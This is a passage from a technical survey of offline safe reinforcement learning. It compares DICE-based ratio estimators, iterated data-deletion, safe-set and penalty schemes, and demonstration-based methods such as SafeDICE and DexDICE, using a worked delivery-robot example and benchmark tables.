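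Mao and colleagues argue for keeping the constraint on states, because a policy that enters unfamiliar states hasn't learned how to act there. They keep only the part of the backward gradient that is perpendicular to the forward gradient, so that the two gradients cannot cancel. This method had the highest average score on the nine locomotion datasets above, about 85. In Kim and colleagues' small problems, however, its weights generally satisfied neither the flow constraint nor the condition for action ratios, so they are unsuitable for estimating cost.

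### How accurate the corrected estimates are

The cleanest check of the theory comes from 300 small random problems that Kim and colleagues generated, each with 30 states, four actions and a log of 30 trajectories. The weights from OptiDICE and from SemiDICE with the state-ratio correction satisfied the flow constraint. Those from uncorrected SemiDICE and from f-DVL at $b = 0.5$ violated it but satisfied the condition for action ratios.

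A second experiment measured how well the weights predict a policy's discounted reward on three simulated robots. It compared the uncorrected and corrected weights with two existing estimators, DualDICE (by Nachum and colleagues) and IHOPE. IHOPE also derives a state ratio from action ratios, but by training against an adversarial network. The table gives the root mean square error of each estimate.

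| Estimator | Hopping robot | Running robot | Walking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiDICE, action ratio only | 90.6 | 87.6 | 111.6 |
| SemiDICE with the state ratio | 20.7 | 26.4 | 9.2 |
| DualDICE | 58.1 | 162.8 | 20.5 |
| IHOPE | 78.6 | 57.9 | 90.0 |

The correction reduces the error by a factor of between three and twelve, and the error fell at all three values of $\alpha$ tested. The comparison with DualDICE is less direct because DualDICE needs an explicit policy, which must first be extracted from the weights. DualDICE also evaluates its network at actions that this policy proposes, including actions that are not in the log, whereas the corrected estimate uses only logged actions.

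These errors concern reward. The same ratios apply to cost, but costs may occur mostly in a few rare states, where the ratios are hardest to estimate. Kim and colleagues write that a constrained SemiDICE without the correction "completely fails" to meet the cost limit, and support this with the proof and the reward errors above. Comparing cost directly with and without the state ratio would provide stronger evidence.

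When the cost limit was tightened in three steps, the cost of CORSDICE's policy fell each time, while some competing methods incurred higher costs under stricter limits. CORSDICE also met the limit on all 38 DSRL tasks in the main comparison. It requires training extra networks, although a full run took only about 200 seconds on one graphics card.

Two sources of error remain even with good ratios. CORSDICE compares a plain cost estimate with the limit, whereas COptiDICE uses an upper bound, so a policy can pass CORSDICE's check because its cost in the log happens to be low. The estimate also discounts later costs, but DSRL counts every cost in full. Kim and colleagues convert the limit by assuming that costs arise at a constant rate. The conversion fails if costs arise late. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the second half of a 1,000-step episode carries less than 1% of the discounted weight, so a policy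 could incur most of its cost there and still appear well within the limit.

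## Iterated schemes for the data, the safe set and the penalty

DICE methods penalise a policy for departing from the logged frequencies. Even with an exact visitation ratio, their solution is therefore a compromise between maximising reward and matching the log, including its bad decisions. With a penalty coefficient $\alpha$ of 2, the delivery robot takes the short route on only half its trips and earns 7.2 per trip, although the log contains every decision it needs to earn 10.2.

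Repeating the correction can weaken this tie to the log. Each round after the first penalises departures from the previous round's solution instead of from the log. The table gives the exact solutions with $\alpha$ fixed at 2 and the cost limit at 0.1.

| Round | Trips on the short route | Trips with speeding | Reward per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 50% | 40% | 7.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 7.2 |
| 2 | 96% | 10% | 9.97 |
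| 3 | 100% | 10% | 10.2 |

Lowering $\alpha$ to 0.6 would reach the same policy in one round, but only because these estimates are exact. With learned values, a small $\alpha$ makes the weights sensitive to tiny errors, so several moderate steps may be safer than one large one.

### Deleting what the last round did not use

Iterative Dual-RL (IDRL), the method of Xu and colleagues, applies this idea by deleting data. Each round has the same steps:

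1. Train the value functions with semi-gradient updates and compute the action ratios.
2. Recover the state ratios and multiply the two to obtain visitation ratios.
3. Delete every transition whose visitation ratio is zero.

IDRL uses a quadratic penalty, which sets some weights to exactly zero, so each round can delete those transitions without a threshold. The next round starts from the remaining transitions. After the last round, IDRL trains the policy to clone the remaining actions, weighted by the final ratios.

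Xu and colleagues prove that the reward never falls from one round to the next. Let $d_k$ be the visitation distribution after round $k$. The next one maximises $\mathbb{E}_{d}[r] - \alpha D_f(d\,\|\,d_k)$. Keeping $d_k$ is always an option and incurs no penalty, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{d_{k+1}}[r] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{d_k}[r] + \alpha D_f(d_{k+1}\,\|\,d_k) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{d_k}[r].$$

Lowering $\alpha$ within a single round has no such guarantee, and according to Xu and colleagues it leads to overestimated values in practice.

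The proof assumes that each solution becomes the next reference, which deletion only approximates. In the first round of the delivery example, the long route has a weight of 1 and speeding a weight of 0.25. Neither weight is zero, so nothing is deleted, and a second round would return 7.2 again. At $\alpha = 0.6$ the long route gets zero weight, but the remaining trips keep their logged proportions. Four in five of them involved speeding, so the next round would start from data with a cost of 0.8 per trip, twice the original.

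A cost limit also weakens the theorem. The proof assumes that the previous distribution is a permitted choice, which is false in the first round if the logged data exceed the limit. This is why the robot's reward drops from 7.8 to 7.2 in that round. Each round's solution meets the limit, so the reward cannot fall in later rounds.

### Better data, but less of it

Deletion improves the average quality of the data but leaves fewer examples to clone. A second theorem states the trade-off. If $N_k$ transitions remain before a round and $N_{k+1}$ after it, the cloned policy falls short of the remaining data's value by an amount of order

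$$\frac{|\mathcal S|\,H^2}{N_{k+1} + (N_k - N_{k+1})/w_{\max}},$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states, $H$ the number of steps and $w_{\max}$ the largest state ratio. Suppose a round keeps 20,000 of 100,000 transitions and $w_{\max}$ is 5. The denominator is then 36,000 instead of 100,000, so this part of the bound is 2.8 times as large as it would be without deletion. Each round pays off only if the data improve by more than this.

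On standard tasks without costs, two rounds did clearly better than one.

| Version | Locomotion | Mazes | Kitchen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDRL, two rounds | 90.8 | 80.3 | 74.8 |
| One round | 73.2 | 68.8 | 70.5 |
| Filtering by action ratio | 56.8 | 51.3 | 67.8 |

The second round adds a million training steps as well as a filter, so some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than the deletion. The last row doesn't have this confound, and it suggests that repetition does harm with the wrong ratio.

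Choosing single transitions also beat choosing whole trajectories. In the two largest mazes, cloning the best few per cent of trajectories scored 0 and 6, while IDRL scored 60 and 54. A maze solution can combine the useful parts of several failed attempts. Choosing single transitions is riskier when the aim is safety, because a segment can look safe even though it leads to a violation after it ends.

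Xu and colleagues also tested IDRL on logs of almost entirely random behaviour. Each log had a million transitions from a simulated robot, of which an expert produced 1%, 5% or 10%. After three rounds, IDRL outperformed plain cloning and two methods that reweight the data without deleting any. These logs resemble a safety log in which careful behaviour is rare. However, a filter based on reward removes random actions because they earn little, whereas it could keep unsafe actions, which often earn more than careful ones.

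On the delivery log, a version of IDRL that used only reward would keep the speeding trips. With a small $\alpha$, it would give the ten slow crossings zero weight and delete them, and no later step could learn to slow down from the remaining data. IDRL therefore has to apply the cost limit before the first deletion. No version of IDRL with a cost limit appears to have been published. The closest design is CORSDICE, which computes the same kind of corrected ratio on a penalised reward but does not delete any data.

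### The order of deletion

An operator might adapt the loop to safety by deleting every decision whose estimated cost exceeds the limit. Suppose the estimates come from the expectile critic at $t = 0.1$, which is weighted towards the lowest logged costs but still estimates the short route's cost at 0.31.

| Decision | Times in the log | Estimated cost | Delete everything above 0.1 | Delete speeding, then refit the critic |
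|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot, long route | 50 | 0 | Kept | Kept |
| Depot, short route | 50 | 0.31 | Deleted | Kept, new estimate 0 |
| Crossing, slow | 10 | 0 | Kept | Kept |
| Crossing, speed | 40 | 1 | Deleted | Deleted |
| Best reward from the remaining data | | | 4 | 10 |

Both procedures delete the speeding. The first also deletes the decisions at the depot to take the short route, because of danger that came entirely from the speeding. The ten slow crossings stay in the data, but no remaining decision leads to them. Refitting the critic now would give the crossing a cost of 0, but it would not restore the deleted decisions. Xu and colleagues mention a related risk, that a model could behave dangerously if the filter removes crucial transitions.

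An operator can avoid this mistake by starting with a high threshold, refitting the critic after each deletion and lowering the threshold gradually. If a decision has no cost of its own, its estimate is at most that of the worst decision that can follow it. The highest estimates in the log therefore belong to decisions that are themselves costly, apart from ties. In this example, a first threshold of 0.5 removes only the speeding. After refitting, no estimate is above 0.1 and the deletion ends.

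This order has drawbacks too. It removes all speeding, so the robot gives up the 0.2 per trip that the limit would have allowed. It can also leave a state with no logged actions. If every robot that approached the crossing fast then sped through it, deleting those decisions would leave the critic with no data on what follows a fast approach, and the critic might predict a cost of zero. The loop therefore also needs a rule that counts a state as unsafe if it has no safe actions left.

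### Shrinking the set of safe states

MoViL, the method in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* from November 2026, is built on that rule. It keeps the log intact and repeatedly shrinks a set of states. The first set, $\mathcal K_0$, contains every state that does not itself break the safety rule. Each further set is

$$\mathcal K_{k+1} = \{\, s \in \mathcal K_k : \text{some action leads from } s \text{ into } \mathcal K_k \text{ with certainty} \,\}.$$

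From any state in $\mathcal K_k$, some policy can therefore stay safe for at least $k$ more steps. The sets are nested, and under mild conditions they converge to the set of states from which some policy can stay safe forever. For example, if a car will hit a wall in five steps whatever the driver does, its state is not in $\mathcal K_5$.

MoViL has only a log, so it has to estimate each set. It labels a transition 1 if it involves no violation and its next state belongs to the previous set, and 0 otherwise. A neural network predicts the label from the starting state. Training weights positive labels up to 199 times as heavily as negative ones, and a calibration step then converts the output back into an ordinary probability $\hat p_k(s)$. A state stays in the set if this probability is at least $p_{\min}$, usually 0.1. At the delivery crossing, where ten of the 50 robots slowed, the true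 probability is 0.2.

If the network keeps an unsafe state by mistake, a later round can still remove it, but if it removes a safe state, the nesting prevents that state from returning. The transitions leading into the removed state then get the label 0, which makes the preceding states look unsafe as well. On a road with 50 states in a row, each leading only to the next, one wrong exclusion at the far end removes the state before it in the next round, and after 50 rounds the whole road is gone. At the delivery crossing, an estimate of 0.08 instead of 0.2 would exclude the crossing and leave only the long route.

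MoViL guards against this with recorded safe segments, which the paper calls witnesses. If a recorded trajectory continues from a state for at least $k$ steps without a violation, that state stays in the $k$-th set whatever the network predicts:

$$\widehat{\mathcal K}_k = \left(\widehat{\mathcal K}_{k-1} \cap \{ s : \hat p_k(s) \ge p_{\min} \}\right) \cup \mathcal W_k,$$

where $\mathcal W_k$ contains the protected states. The ten slow trips would protect the crossing in this way for as many rounds as their recordings continue safely. Protection runs out near the end of a recording, when too few steps remain to count, and it applies only to the recorded states themselves. For similar states that nobody recorded, MoViL still depends on the network.

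It also assumes that outcomes don't depend on chance. If a brake fault caused the speeding at random, the ten lucky trips would mean that only MoViL's separate check on actions could rule out the crossing.

A recovery theorem says when the estimated sets can be trusted. Suppose that from every state in some safe region, the behaviour policy had a probability of at least $a$ of staying in the region without a violation. Suppose also that the network never underestimates the label's probability by more than $\varepsilon_-$ or overestimates it by more than $\varepsilon_+$. If transitions are deterministic and

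$$\varepsilon_+ < p_{\min} \le a - \varepsilon_- ,$$

then MoViL keeps the whole region and, in the limit, accepts no state from which a violation is unavoidable. With $a = 0.2$ and $p_{\min} = 0.1$, the network may underestimate by up to 0.1 and overestimate by anything less than 0.1. If only one robot in fifty had slowed, $a$ would be at most 0.02 and the same threshold would fail even with perfect estimates, leaving the witnesses as the only protection.

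The rounds end when the set stops shrinking. To detect this, MoViL tracks the share of held-out states that have passed every round so far, and stops once this share has stayed nearly constant over several consecutive checks. A stable set is not necessarily correct, since an empty set is also stable.

### How accurate the safe sets are

A standard numerical method can approximate the true safe set for a simple simulated car closely enough to serve as a reference. The car drives at constant speed, can only steer, and has to avoid a circular obstacle. MoViL and FISOR, the feasibility-guided method with a discounted critic, learned from the same 200,000 logged transitions. A third method, FVI, used the equations of motion.

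| Method | Overlap with the true safe set | Unsafe states accepted | Safe states rejected | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 99.3% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 seconds |
| FISOR | 94.5% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 seconds |
| FVI | 99.1% | 0.21% | 0.91% | about 50 minutes |

The overlap is the number of states in both the predicted and the true set, divided by the number in either. MoViL's overlap passed 99% by the eighth round, and the method stopped after 20 to 23 rounds. It rejected far fewer safe states than FISOR, but FISOR accepted no unsafe ones, and accepting an unsafe state is the more dangerous mistake. The better method depends on how much harm a wrongly accepted state can do.

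MoViL acts with a policy cloned from trajectories with a total cost of at most 10, using only the 20% of these with the highest reward. Before the robot executes the policy's action, two networks estimate the probability that the action will lead safely into the final set. If the lower estimate is at least 0.99, the robot executes the action. Otherwise, it executes whichever of ten candidate actions has the lowest predicted cost.

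MoViL stayed within the cost limit of 10 per episode on each of 17 DSRL tasks. Its average cost was about 4% of the limit on the eight robot tasks and 3% on the nine driving tasks. Its average normalised reward was 0.56 on the robot tasks and 0.58 on the driving tasks, compared with 0.43 and 0.40 for FISOR.

Much of this performance comes from the choice of trajectories. On the robot tasks, the cloned policy without any check on its actions earned the most reward, with an average cost close to the limit. Adding the check lowered the cost but also lost some reward. Always taking the action with the lowest predicted cost earned less reward and had a higher cost than the full method. The cost critic's predictions are based on the robot returning to the old behaviour after the current action, which may explain why the critic works better as a fallback than for choosing every action.

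Removing the witnesses raised the cost and lowered the reward, as the account of spreading exclusions predicts. Varying the threshold $p_{\min}$ gave similar evidence. On a task where a drone flies in a circle, raising $p_{\min}$ from 0.005 to 0.2 reduced both cost and reward. At 0.3 the reward fell further but the cost rose again. A robot that rejects nearly every action has to rely on its fallback, so beyond some point stricter exclusion no longer improves safety. On three tasks, the results barely changed when the safety networks trained on a quarter of the data, although the cloned policy still used all its data.

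### Repeating only the penalty

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, leave both the data and the set of states alone. Their method, O3SRL, alternates between an ordinary offline learner and an update of the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$. In each round it relabels every logged transition with the reward

$$r' = r - \lambda\left(c - (1-\gamma)\kappa\right),$$

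where $\kappa$ is the cost limit. The learner then trains on these rewards as if there were no constraint, and the update uses the result to choose the next $\lambda$.

The update is a no-regret algorithm. Regret is the difference between the total loss from the multipliers actually chosen and the total loss from the best single multiplier in hindsight. An algorithm has no regret if this difference, divided by the number of rounds, approaches zero. Here the loss is the learner's penalised value,

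$$L(D,\lambda) = V_r(D) - \lambda\left(V_c(D) - \kappa\right),$$

where $V_r(D)$ and $V_c(D)$ are the expected reward and cost of a mixture of policies $D$. The learner maximises $L$ and the update minimises it, so $\lambda$ rises when the policy is over the cost limit and falls when it is under.

After $T$ rounds, the guarantee applies to the average mixture $\bar D$ and the average multiplier $\bar\lambda$. Neither side could gain more than $\epsilon$ by changing its choice alone:

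$$L(D,\bar\lambda) - \epsilon \ \le\ L(\bar D,\bar\lambda)\ \le\ L(\bar D,\lambda) + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{offline}} + \frac{R_T}{T},$$

for every mixture $D$ and every $\lambda$ between 0 and a cap $C$. Here $\epsilon_{\text{offline}}$ is the learner's own error, which more rounds cannot reduce, and $R_T$ is the total regret.

This implies a bound on the cost. Let $x$ be the amount by which $\bar D$ exceeds the limit, $V_r^*$ the best permitted reward and $\lambda^*$ the multiplier at the true optimum. Setting $\lambda = C$ on the right and the best permitted policy on the left gives $Cx \le V_r(\bar D) - V_r^* + 2\epsilon$. Exceeding the limit by $x$ can raise the reward by at most $\lambda^* x$, so

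$$x \le \frac{2\epsilon}{C-\lambda^*} \qquad \text{if } C > \lambda^*.$$

For the delivery robot, $\lambda^* = 2$. With a cap of 5 and $\epsilon = 0.15$, the cost could exceed the limit by up to 0.1, reaching twice the limit.

The bound fails if the cap is too low. In the delivery example with a cap of 1, speeding is worth at least 11 and slowing 10, so the robot speeds on every trip. This contradicts Chemingui and colleagues' argument that any positive cap gives an equivalent problem. Their experiments also suggest that the cap matters. With a cap of 2, O3SRL exceeded the cost limit on five of eight DSRL tasks, by a factor of 13 on one. It met the limit on all eight with caps of 5 and 10, though the higher cap usually lowered the reward. An operator with only a log does not know $\lambda^*$ and would have to set a high cap.

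### Choosing among a few penalties

To update $\lambda$ over a continuous range, an algorithm needs to know each new policy's cost, and therefore off-policy evaluation in every round. Chemingui and colleagues avoid this by restricting $\lambda$ to a few candidates and choosing among them with EXP3, an algorithm for repeated choices in which only the chosen option reveals its result. EXP3 assigns a probability to each candidate and draws one. After the learner has trained with it, the candidate's probability changes from $P$ to an amount proportional to

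$$P\,\exp\left(-\eta\,\tilde V/P\right),$$

where $\tilde V$ is an estimate of the penalised value and $\eta$ sets the step size. The division by $P$ compensates for candidates that EXP3 seldom draws.

This greatly reduces the computation in each round. O3SRL needs one run of an offline learner per round, whereas an earlier scheme by Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) required two runs and four off-policy evaluations. O3SRL still needs some evaluation, because its theory assumes that $\tilde V$ is correct on average. The offline learner has to supply that estimate, which includes any bias in its critic. CORSDICE, by contrast, needs an explicit cost estimate for every update of $\lambda$.

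For the delivery robot, suppose there are five evenly spaced candidates and the learner finds the best policy for each.

| $\lambda$ | Best policy on the short route | Penalised value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always speed | 12 |
| 1.25 | Always speed | 10.875 |
| 2.5 | Always slow | 10.25 |
| 3.75 | Always slow | 10.375 |
| 5 | Always slow | 10.5 |

EXP3 comes to favour the lowest value, at $\lambda = 2.5$, and the robot always slows. It earns 10 with zero cost, close to the best possible 10.2.

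The outcome depends on the candidates. If one of them were 1.95 instead of 1.25, its penalised value would be $12 - 1.95 \times 0.9 = 10.245$, just below the 10.25 at $\lambda = 2.5$. EXP3 would then favour 1.95, and the robot would speed on every trip at ten times the limit. The example exposes a gap in the proof, because EXP3's standard regret bound requires the losses in each round to be fixed before the algorithm draws a candidate, but here the learner trains on whichever penalty is drawn.

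The formal bound would be loose even without that gap. For $K$ candidates, it includes a term of $H/K$ for the spacing between them, where $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and five candidates, this term is 20, while a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted return of 100.

### The last policy and the average policy

The guarantee applies to the average of all the policies, but storing every one would take too much memory, so O3SRL returns only the last. It also takes ten gradient steps between updates of $\lambda$, instead of training the learner to convergence.

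*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) explains that the first shortcut matters because an operator deploys a single policy, not an average. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) gives an example in which danger lies on both sides of a safe region. A mixture of policies that veer left and policies that veer right can satisfy a constraint on average because the deviations cancel, even though every policy in the mixture violates it.

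Costs that are never negative cannot cancel like this, but the average can still be low when one of the policies is dangerous. If nine delivery policies always slow down and one always speeds, their average cost is 0.1, but whichever one the operator deploys has a cost of 0 or 1. The short training rounds may reduce this problem, since ten steps change a policy only slightly and the last policy has been shaped by many recent penalties, but no theorem guarantees this.

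In experiments, O3SRL with five candidate penalties met a limit of 5 per episode on all eight robot tasks, and a limit of 10 on six of seven further tasks. Chemingui and colleagues also varied the number of candidates on six tasks. With only two, no penalty and the maximum, the method still met the limit on all six, at slightly lower reward. Replacing the underlying learner with IQL gave similar results.

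Chemingui and colleagues also compared O3SRL with fixed penalties on the circling drone. At a limit of 5, O3SRL earned a normalised reward of 0.49, against 0.47 for the best fixed penalty that met the limit, so adaptation gained little. At a limit of 40, the scores were 0.65 and 0.52. O3SRL scored 0.45 at this higher limit when its candidate penalties were evenly spaced, and reached 0.65 once more of them were placed at the low end. An operator therefore does not have to choose a single penalty, but still has to choose a sensible range and spacing for the candidates.

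### What each scheme can undo

| Scheme | What it repeats | What it can undo | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDRL | Ratio estimation and deletion of transitions | Nothing it has deleted | After a preset number of rounds |
| MoViL | Removal of states from the safe set | A wrong acceptance, but not a wrong exclusion | When the set stops shrinking, or at a maximum number of rounds |
| O3SRL | Offline learning and the choice of penalty | Any earlier penalty | After a preset number of training steps |

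An iterated scheme is riskiest when it takes a permanent step based on an estimate that depends on decisions a later step would change. The short route's cost of 0.31 is such an estimate, since it falls to 0 once the speeding is gone. O3SRL can recover from a bad penalty because the full log is still available in the next round. But when most of that log is unsafe, O3SRL can only stop the unsafe transitions from influencing the learner by making them unattractive.

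Some methods avoid the loop. Brahmanage and Kumar estimate the lowest achievable cost independently of the policy, so the estimate does not need revising when the policy changes, but any error in it goes uncorrected.

When a scheme deletes data, the simplest safeguard is to exclude the deleted data from only one use. MoViL clones only selected trajectories but trains its safety networks on the unselected ones as well. If the selection is too strict, the operator can redo it from the original log.

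## Using safe or unsafe demonstrations as the reference

Most of the methods so far start from a log with a reward and a cost at every step. Those numbers are difficult to define for a task such as considerate driving. Pointing to examples is often easier, and some collections of bad examples already exist, such as dashcam footage of accidents or chatbot replies that users have reported. In this setting, a demonstration is a recorded trajectory that somebody has chosen as an example to follow or avoid. The DICE methods below estimate visitation ratios much as COptiDICE does, but they define their goal using sets of demonstrations instead of reward and cost labels.

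### Subtracting the unwanted behaviour

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDICE*, start with a large unlabelled log and a few demonstrations of unwanted behaviour. Simply moving the policy as far as possible from the unwanted demonstrations fails, because the KL divergence has no upper limit and training can blow up. They assume instead that the log mixes exactly two kinds of behaviour:

$$d^{D} = (1-\eta)\,d^{S} + \eta\,d^{N}.$$

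Here $d^{D}$ is the visitation distribution of the log, $d^{N}$ that of the unwanted demonstrations, $d^{S}$ that of the safe remainder, and $\eta$ the unknown share of unwanted behaviour. Solving for $d^{S}$ gives the policy a distribution to match:

$$\min_{\pi}\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(d^{\pi}\ \Big\|\ \frac{d^{D}-\eta\,d^{N}}{1-\eta}\right).$$

A classifier trained to distinguish the unwanted demonstrations from the logged data gives the ratio $d^{N}/d^{D}$. The rest follows the usual DICE derivation, with the reward replaced by the logarithm of $(1-\eta\,d^{N}/d^{D})/(1-\eta)$.

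If $\eta$ is too small, some unwanted behaviour stays in the target. If it is too large, some frequencies in the target become negative. SafeDICE therefore takes the largest value that keeps them all at zero or above:

$$\hat\eta = \min_{s,a}\ \frac{d^{D}(s,a)}{d^{N}(s,a)} .$$

Suppose the delivery operator marks a few of the speeding trips as unwanted. Each marked trip takes the short route once and speeds once. Across the whole log, 0.5 of trips take the short route and 0.4 speed. Dividing the log's frequencies by those of the marked trips gives ratios of 0.5 and 0.4, and the smaller one equals the share of speeding trips in the log.

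| State and action | Visits per trip in the log | 0.4 × visits in the unwanted trips | Difference divided by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot, long route | 0.5 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Depot, short route | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.17 |
| Crossing, slow | 0.1 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Crossing, speed | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

The last column describes the 60 safe trips, so SafeDICE would recover the same policy as cloning them, without a label on every trip.

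With exact frequencies, the choice of $\eta$ introduces little error. If some state-action pair is at most $\varepsilon$ times as common in the safe behaviour as in the unwanted behaviour, the estimated safe distribution misplaces at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the visits. The printed bound, $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, results from a sign error in the proof. The estimate is less reliable with a learned classifier. The minimum is taken over every pair in the log, so a single pair that the classifier wrongly rates as typical of unwanted behaviour can pull $\hat\eta$ towards zero, where the method just imitates the whole log.

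The unwanted demonstrations also have to cover every kind of unwanted behavior in the log. If ten of the forty speeding trips took place at night and the operator marked only daytime ones, SafeDICE would subtract the 30 daytime speeding trips and treat the night-time speeding as safe. The policy's cost would be 10/70, or about 0.14, which is over the limit.

Jang and colleagues tested SafeDICE on five simulated tasks, with 10 to 80 unwanted demonstrations and 2,000 to 5,000 unlabelled ones. It generally had lower costs than four other methods given the same information. But in the task of swinging up a pole on a cart, 34% of its runs violated the limit, compared with 48% for plain cloning and 6% for COptiDICE, which had full reward and cost labels. Jang and colleagues note that some starting positions make a violation unavoidable, but COptiDICE's result suggests that most of SafeDICE's violations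 were avoidable.

Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) point out in *OSIL* that the costs in a real log usually span a range, so their method drops the assumption that the log contains only two kinds of behaviour. On most of the six DSRL tasks they tested with such logs, SafeDICE performed much like plain cloning. OSIL infers a cost between 0 and 1 for each state-action pair by training a network to give short clips of unwanted trajectories a higher total cost than clips from the log. It then clones the log while a critic trained on the inferred costs pushes the policy towards safer actions.

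Comparisons between clips show which is worse but not how much cost is acceptable, so OSIL cannot enforce a particular cost limit. The user sets the strength of the penalty, and Burnwal and colleagues used different values for speed-limit and navigation tasks. In their tests, OSIL was safer than SafeDICE at similar reward. OSIL did worse when it had fewer unwanted trajectories or when more of them were mislabelled. When the unwanted trajectories also earned little reward, none of the tested methods learned a safe policy.

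### How often, or whether at all

SafeDICE would send the delivery robot along the long route five times in six, as cloning the safe trips would, although the preference for that route had nothing to do with safety. In one of Jang and colleagues' tests, the safe policy that generated part of the log earned a reward of 8.3, while the unsafe policy earned 21.9. SafeDICE's reward was also low.

Any method that matches the frequencies of safe behaviour has this weakness. A divergence penalty depends on how often a policy takes an action relative to the reference, whereas a support constraint only limits which actions it may take.

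To compare the two, we take the 60 safe trips as the reference and assume for now that the reward is known. We use the quadratic penalty from the earlier delivery calculations, with coefficient $\alpha$.

| Restriction | Share of trips on the short route | Reward per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.5 | 100% | 10 |
| Penalty, $\alpha = 1$ | 62% | 7.7 |
| Penalty, $\alpha = 2$ | 39% | 6.4 |
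| Penalty, very large $\alpha$ | 17% | 5 |
| Support constraint | 100% | 10 |

Neither restriction allows speeding, because none of the safe trips include it. The penalty also discourages the short route, even though every safe robot that took it slowed at the crossing and caused no harm.

The penalty does have one advantage over a support constraint, because it limits how heavily a policy can rely on thin evidence. A policy that always slows on the short route, for example, does so six times as often as the safe robots did, with only ten trips as evidence.

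### Matching one set inside the support of another

A support constraint rules actions out but gives no reason to prefer one of the remaining actions. Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, take that preference from a second set of demonstrations. One set is safe but possibly slow or inefficient. The other performs well but may be unsafe. DexDICE looks for the visitation distribution $d$ closest to that of the high-performing set, $d^{P}$, among those that stay inside the support of the safe set:

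$$\begin{aligned}
\min_{d \ge 0}\quad & D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d\,\|\,d^{P}) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{s,a} \mathbf{1}_S(s,a)\,d(s,a) = 1, \\
& \text{the flow constraint in every state.}
\end{aligned}$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}_S$ is 1 for pairs in the safe support and 0 elsewhere. The frequencies in $d$ sum to one, so the first condition holds only if $d$ is zero outside that support.

An unlabelled log supplies the transitions. With a multiplier $\lambda$ for the support condition and $\nu(s)$ for the flow constraint, the best ratio between $d$ and the log is

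$$w^{*}(s,a) = \exp\left(e(s,a)-1\right), \qquad e(s,a) = \log\frac{d^{P}(s,a)}{d^{D}(s,a)} + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}_S(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\nu(s')] - \nu(s),$$

and training solves

$$\min_{\nu,\lambda}\ (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}\left[\nu(s_0)\right] - \lambda + \mathbb{E}_{d^{D}}\left[w^{*}(s,a)\right].$$

The log ratio replaces the reward in COptiDICE, and $\lambda$ acts as a bonus for safe pairs instead of a penalty on pairs that incur cost. The policy then clones the logged actions, weighted by $w^{*}$.

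For the delivery robot, suppose the high-performing set is the 50 trips on the short route, 40 of which sped, and the safe set is the 60 trips without cost. No trip in the first set takes the long route and no trip in the second speeds, so the only policy consistent with both sets takes the short route and slows. It earns 10 per trip at no cost.

The exponential in $w^{*}$ is never zero, so the constraint holds exactly only in the limit $\lambda \to \infty$. Training uses a finite $\lambda$, which makes the hard constraint a strong preference. At the crossing, slowing and speeding have relative weights of $0.2\,e^{\lambda}$ and $0.8$, so the robot speeds on 10% of trips at $\lambda = 3.6$ and on 2.6% at $\lambda = 5$.

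DexDICE also has no reward signal from which to learn that slowing down on the short route is better than taking the long route. It relies only on what the high-performing robots did. If the high-performing set had mistakenly included ten long-route trips, the closest safe match would take the long route on about 41% of trips and earn 7.5.

Seo and colleagues first compared the two kinds of restriction in an 11-by-11 grid, where they could calculate every distribution exactly. Unsafe zones lay along the diagonal between the start and the goal. They varied how safe the high-performing behaviour was and how efficient the safe behaviour was, over 50 random layouts. The support constraint kept the reward high and the cost low throughout. With the divergence penalty, the reward fell as the safe behaviour became less efficient. Both versions used whichever setting scored best in the true environment,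 so the comparison shows the effect of the restriction without the difficulty of estimating the support.

### Ten demonstrations of each kind

The main experiments covered 38 DSRL tasks. For each task, the safe set contained ten randomly chosen trajectories with a total cost under the limit. The high-performing set contained ten trajectories with a higher reward than 90% of the safe trajectories. The whole dataset, without labels, was used as the log.

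Two comparison methods replace the support constraint with a KL penalty towards the safe demonstrations, with its coefficient fixed at 0.1. One trains on the safe demonstrations alone and the other on the whole log. A third method clones every logged pair that DexDICE estimates to be in the safe support. The last three columns give average normalised rewards.

| Method | Tasks within the cost limit | Tasks where it was the best safe method | 21 Safety Gymnasium tasks | 8 Bullet tasks | 9 driving tasks |
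|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DexDICE | 31 | 19 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Penalty, safe demonstrations only | 32 | 9 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Penalty, whole log | 12 | 5 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Cloning the estimated support | 19 | 5 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.25 |

DexDICE earned a higher reward than the penalty method trained on safe demonstrations alone, but it was no safer. The penalty method trained on the whole log is a closer comparison because it learns from the same data as DexDICE, and it was far less safe than DexDICE. A coefficient above 0.1 might have narrowed that gap while lowering reward, but Seo and colleagues did not vary it on these tasks. The last row is consistent with the earlier finding that cloning safe-looking pieces of trajectories is unreliable.

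DexDICE exceeded the limit on seven tasks. The worst were a car on a circular track, at twice the limit, and a difficult driving task, at 1.76 times the limit. Choosing the support threshold separately for each task would have brought five of the seven within the limit, but that choice relied on running the policies in the simulator. In separate experiments where Seo and colleagues controlled the mix of data, DexDICE had difficulty when it had only two safe demonstrations, and also when only one in twenty high-performing demonstrations was safe.

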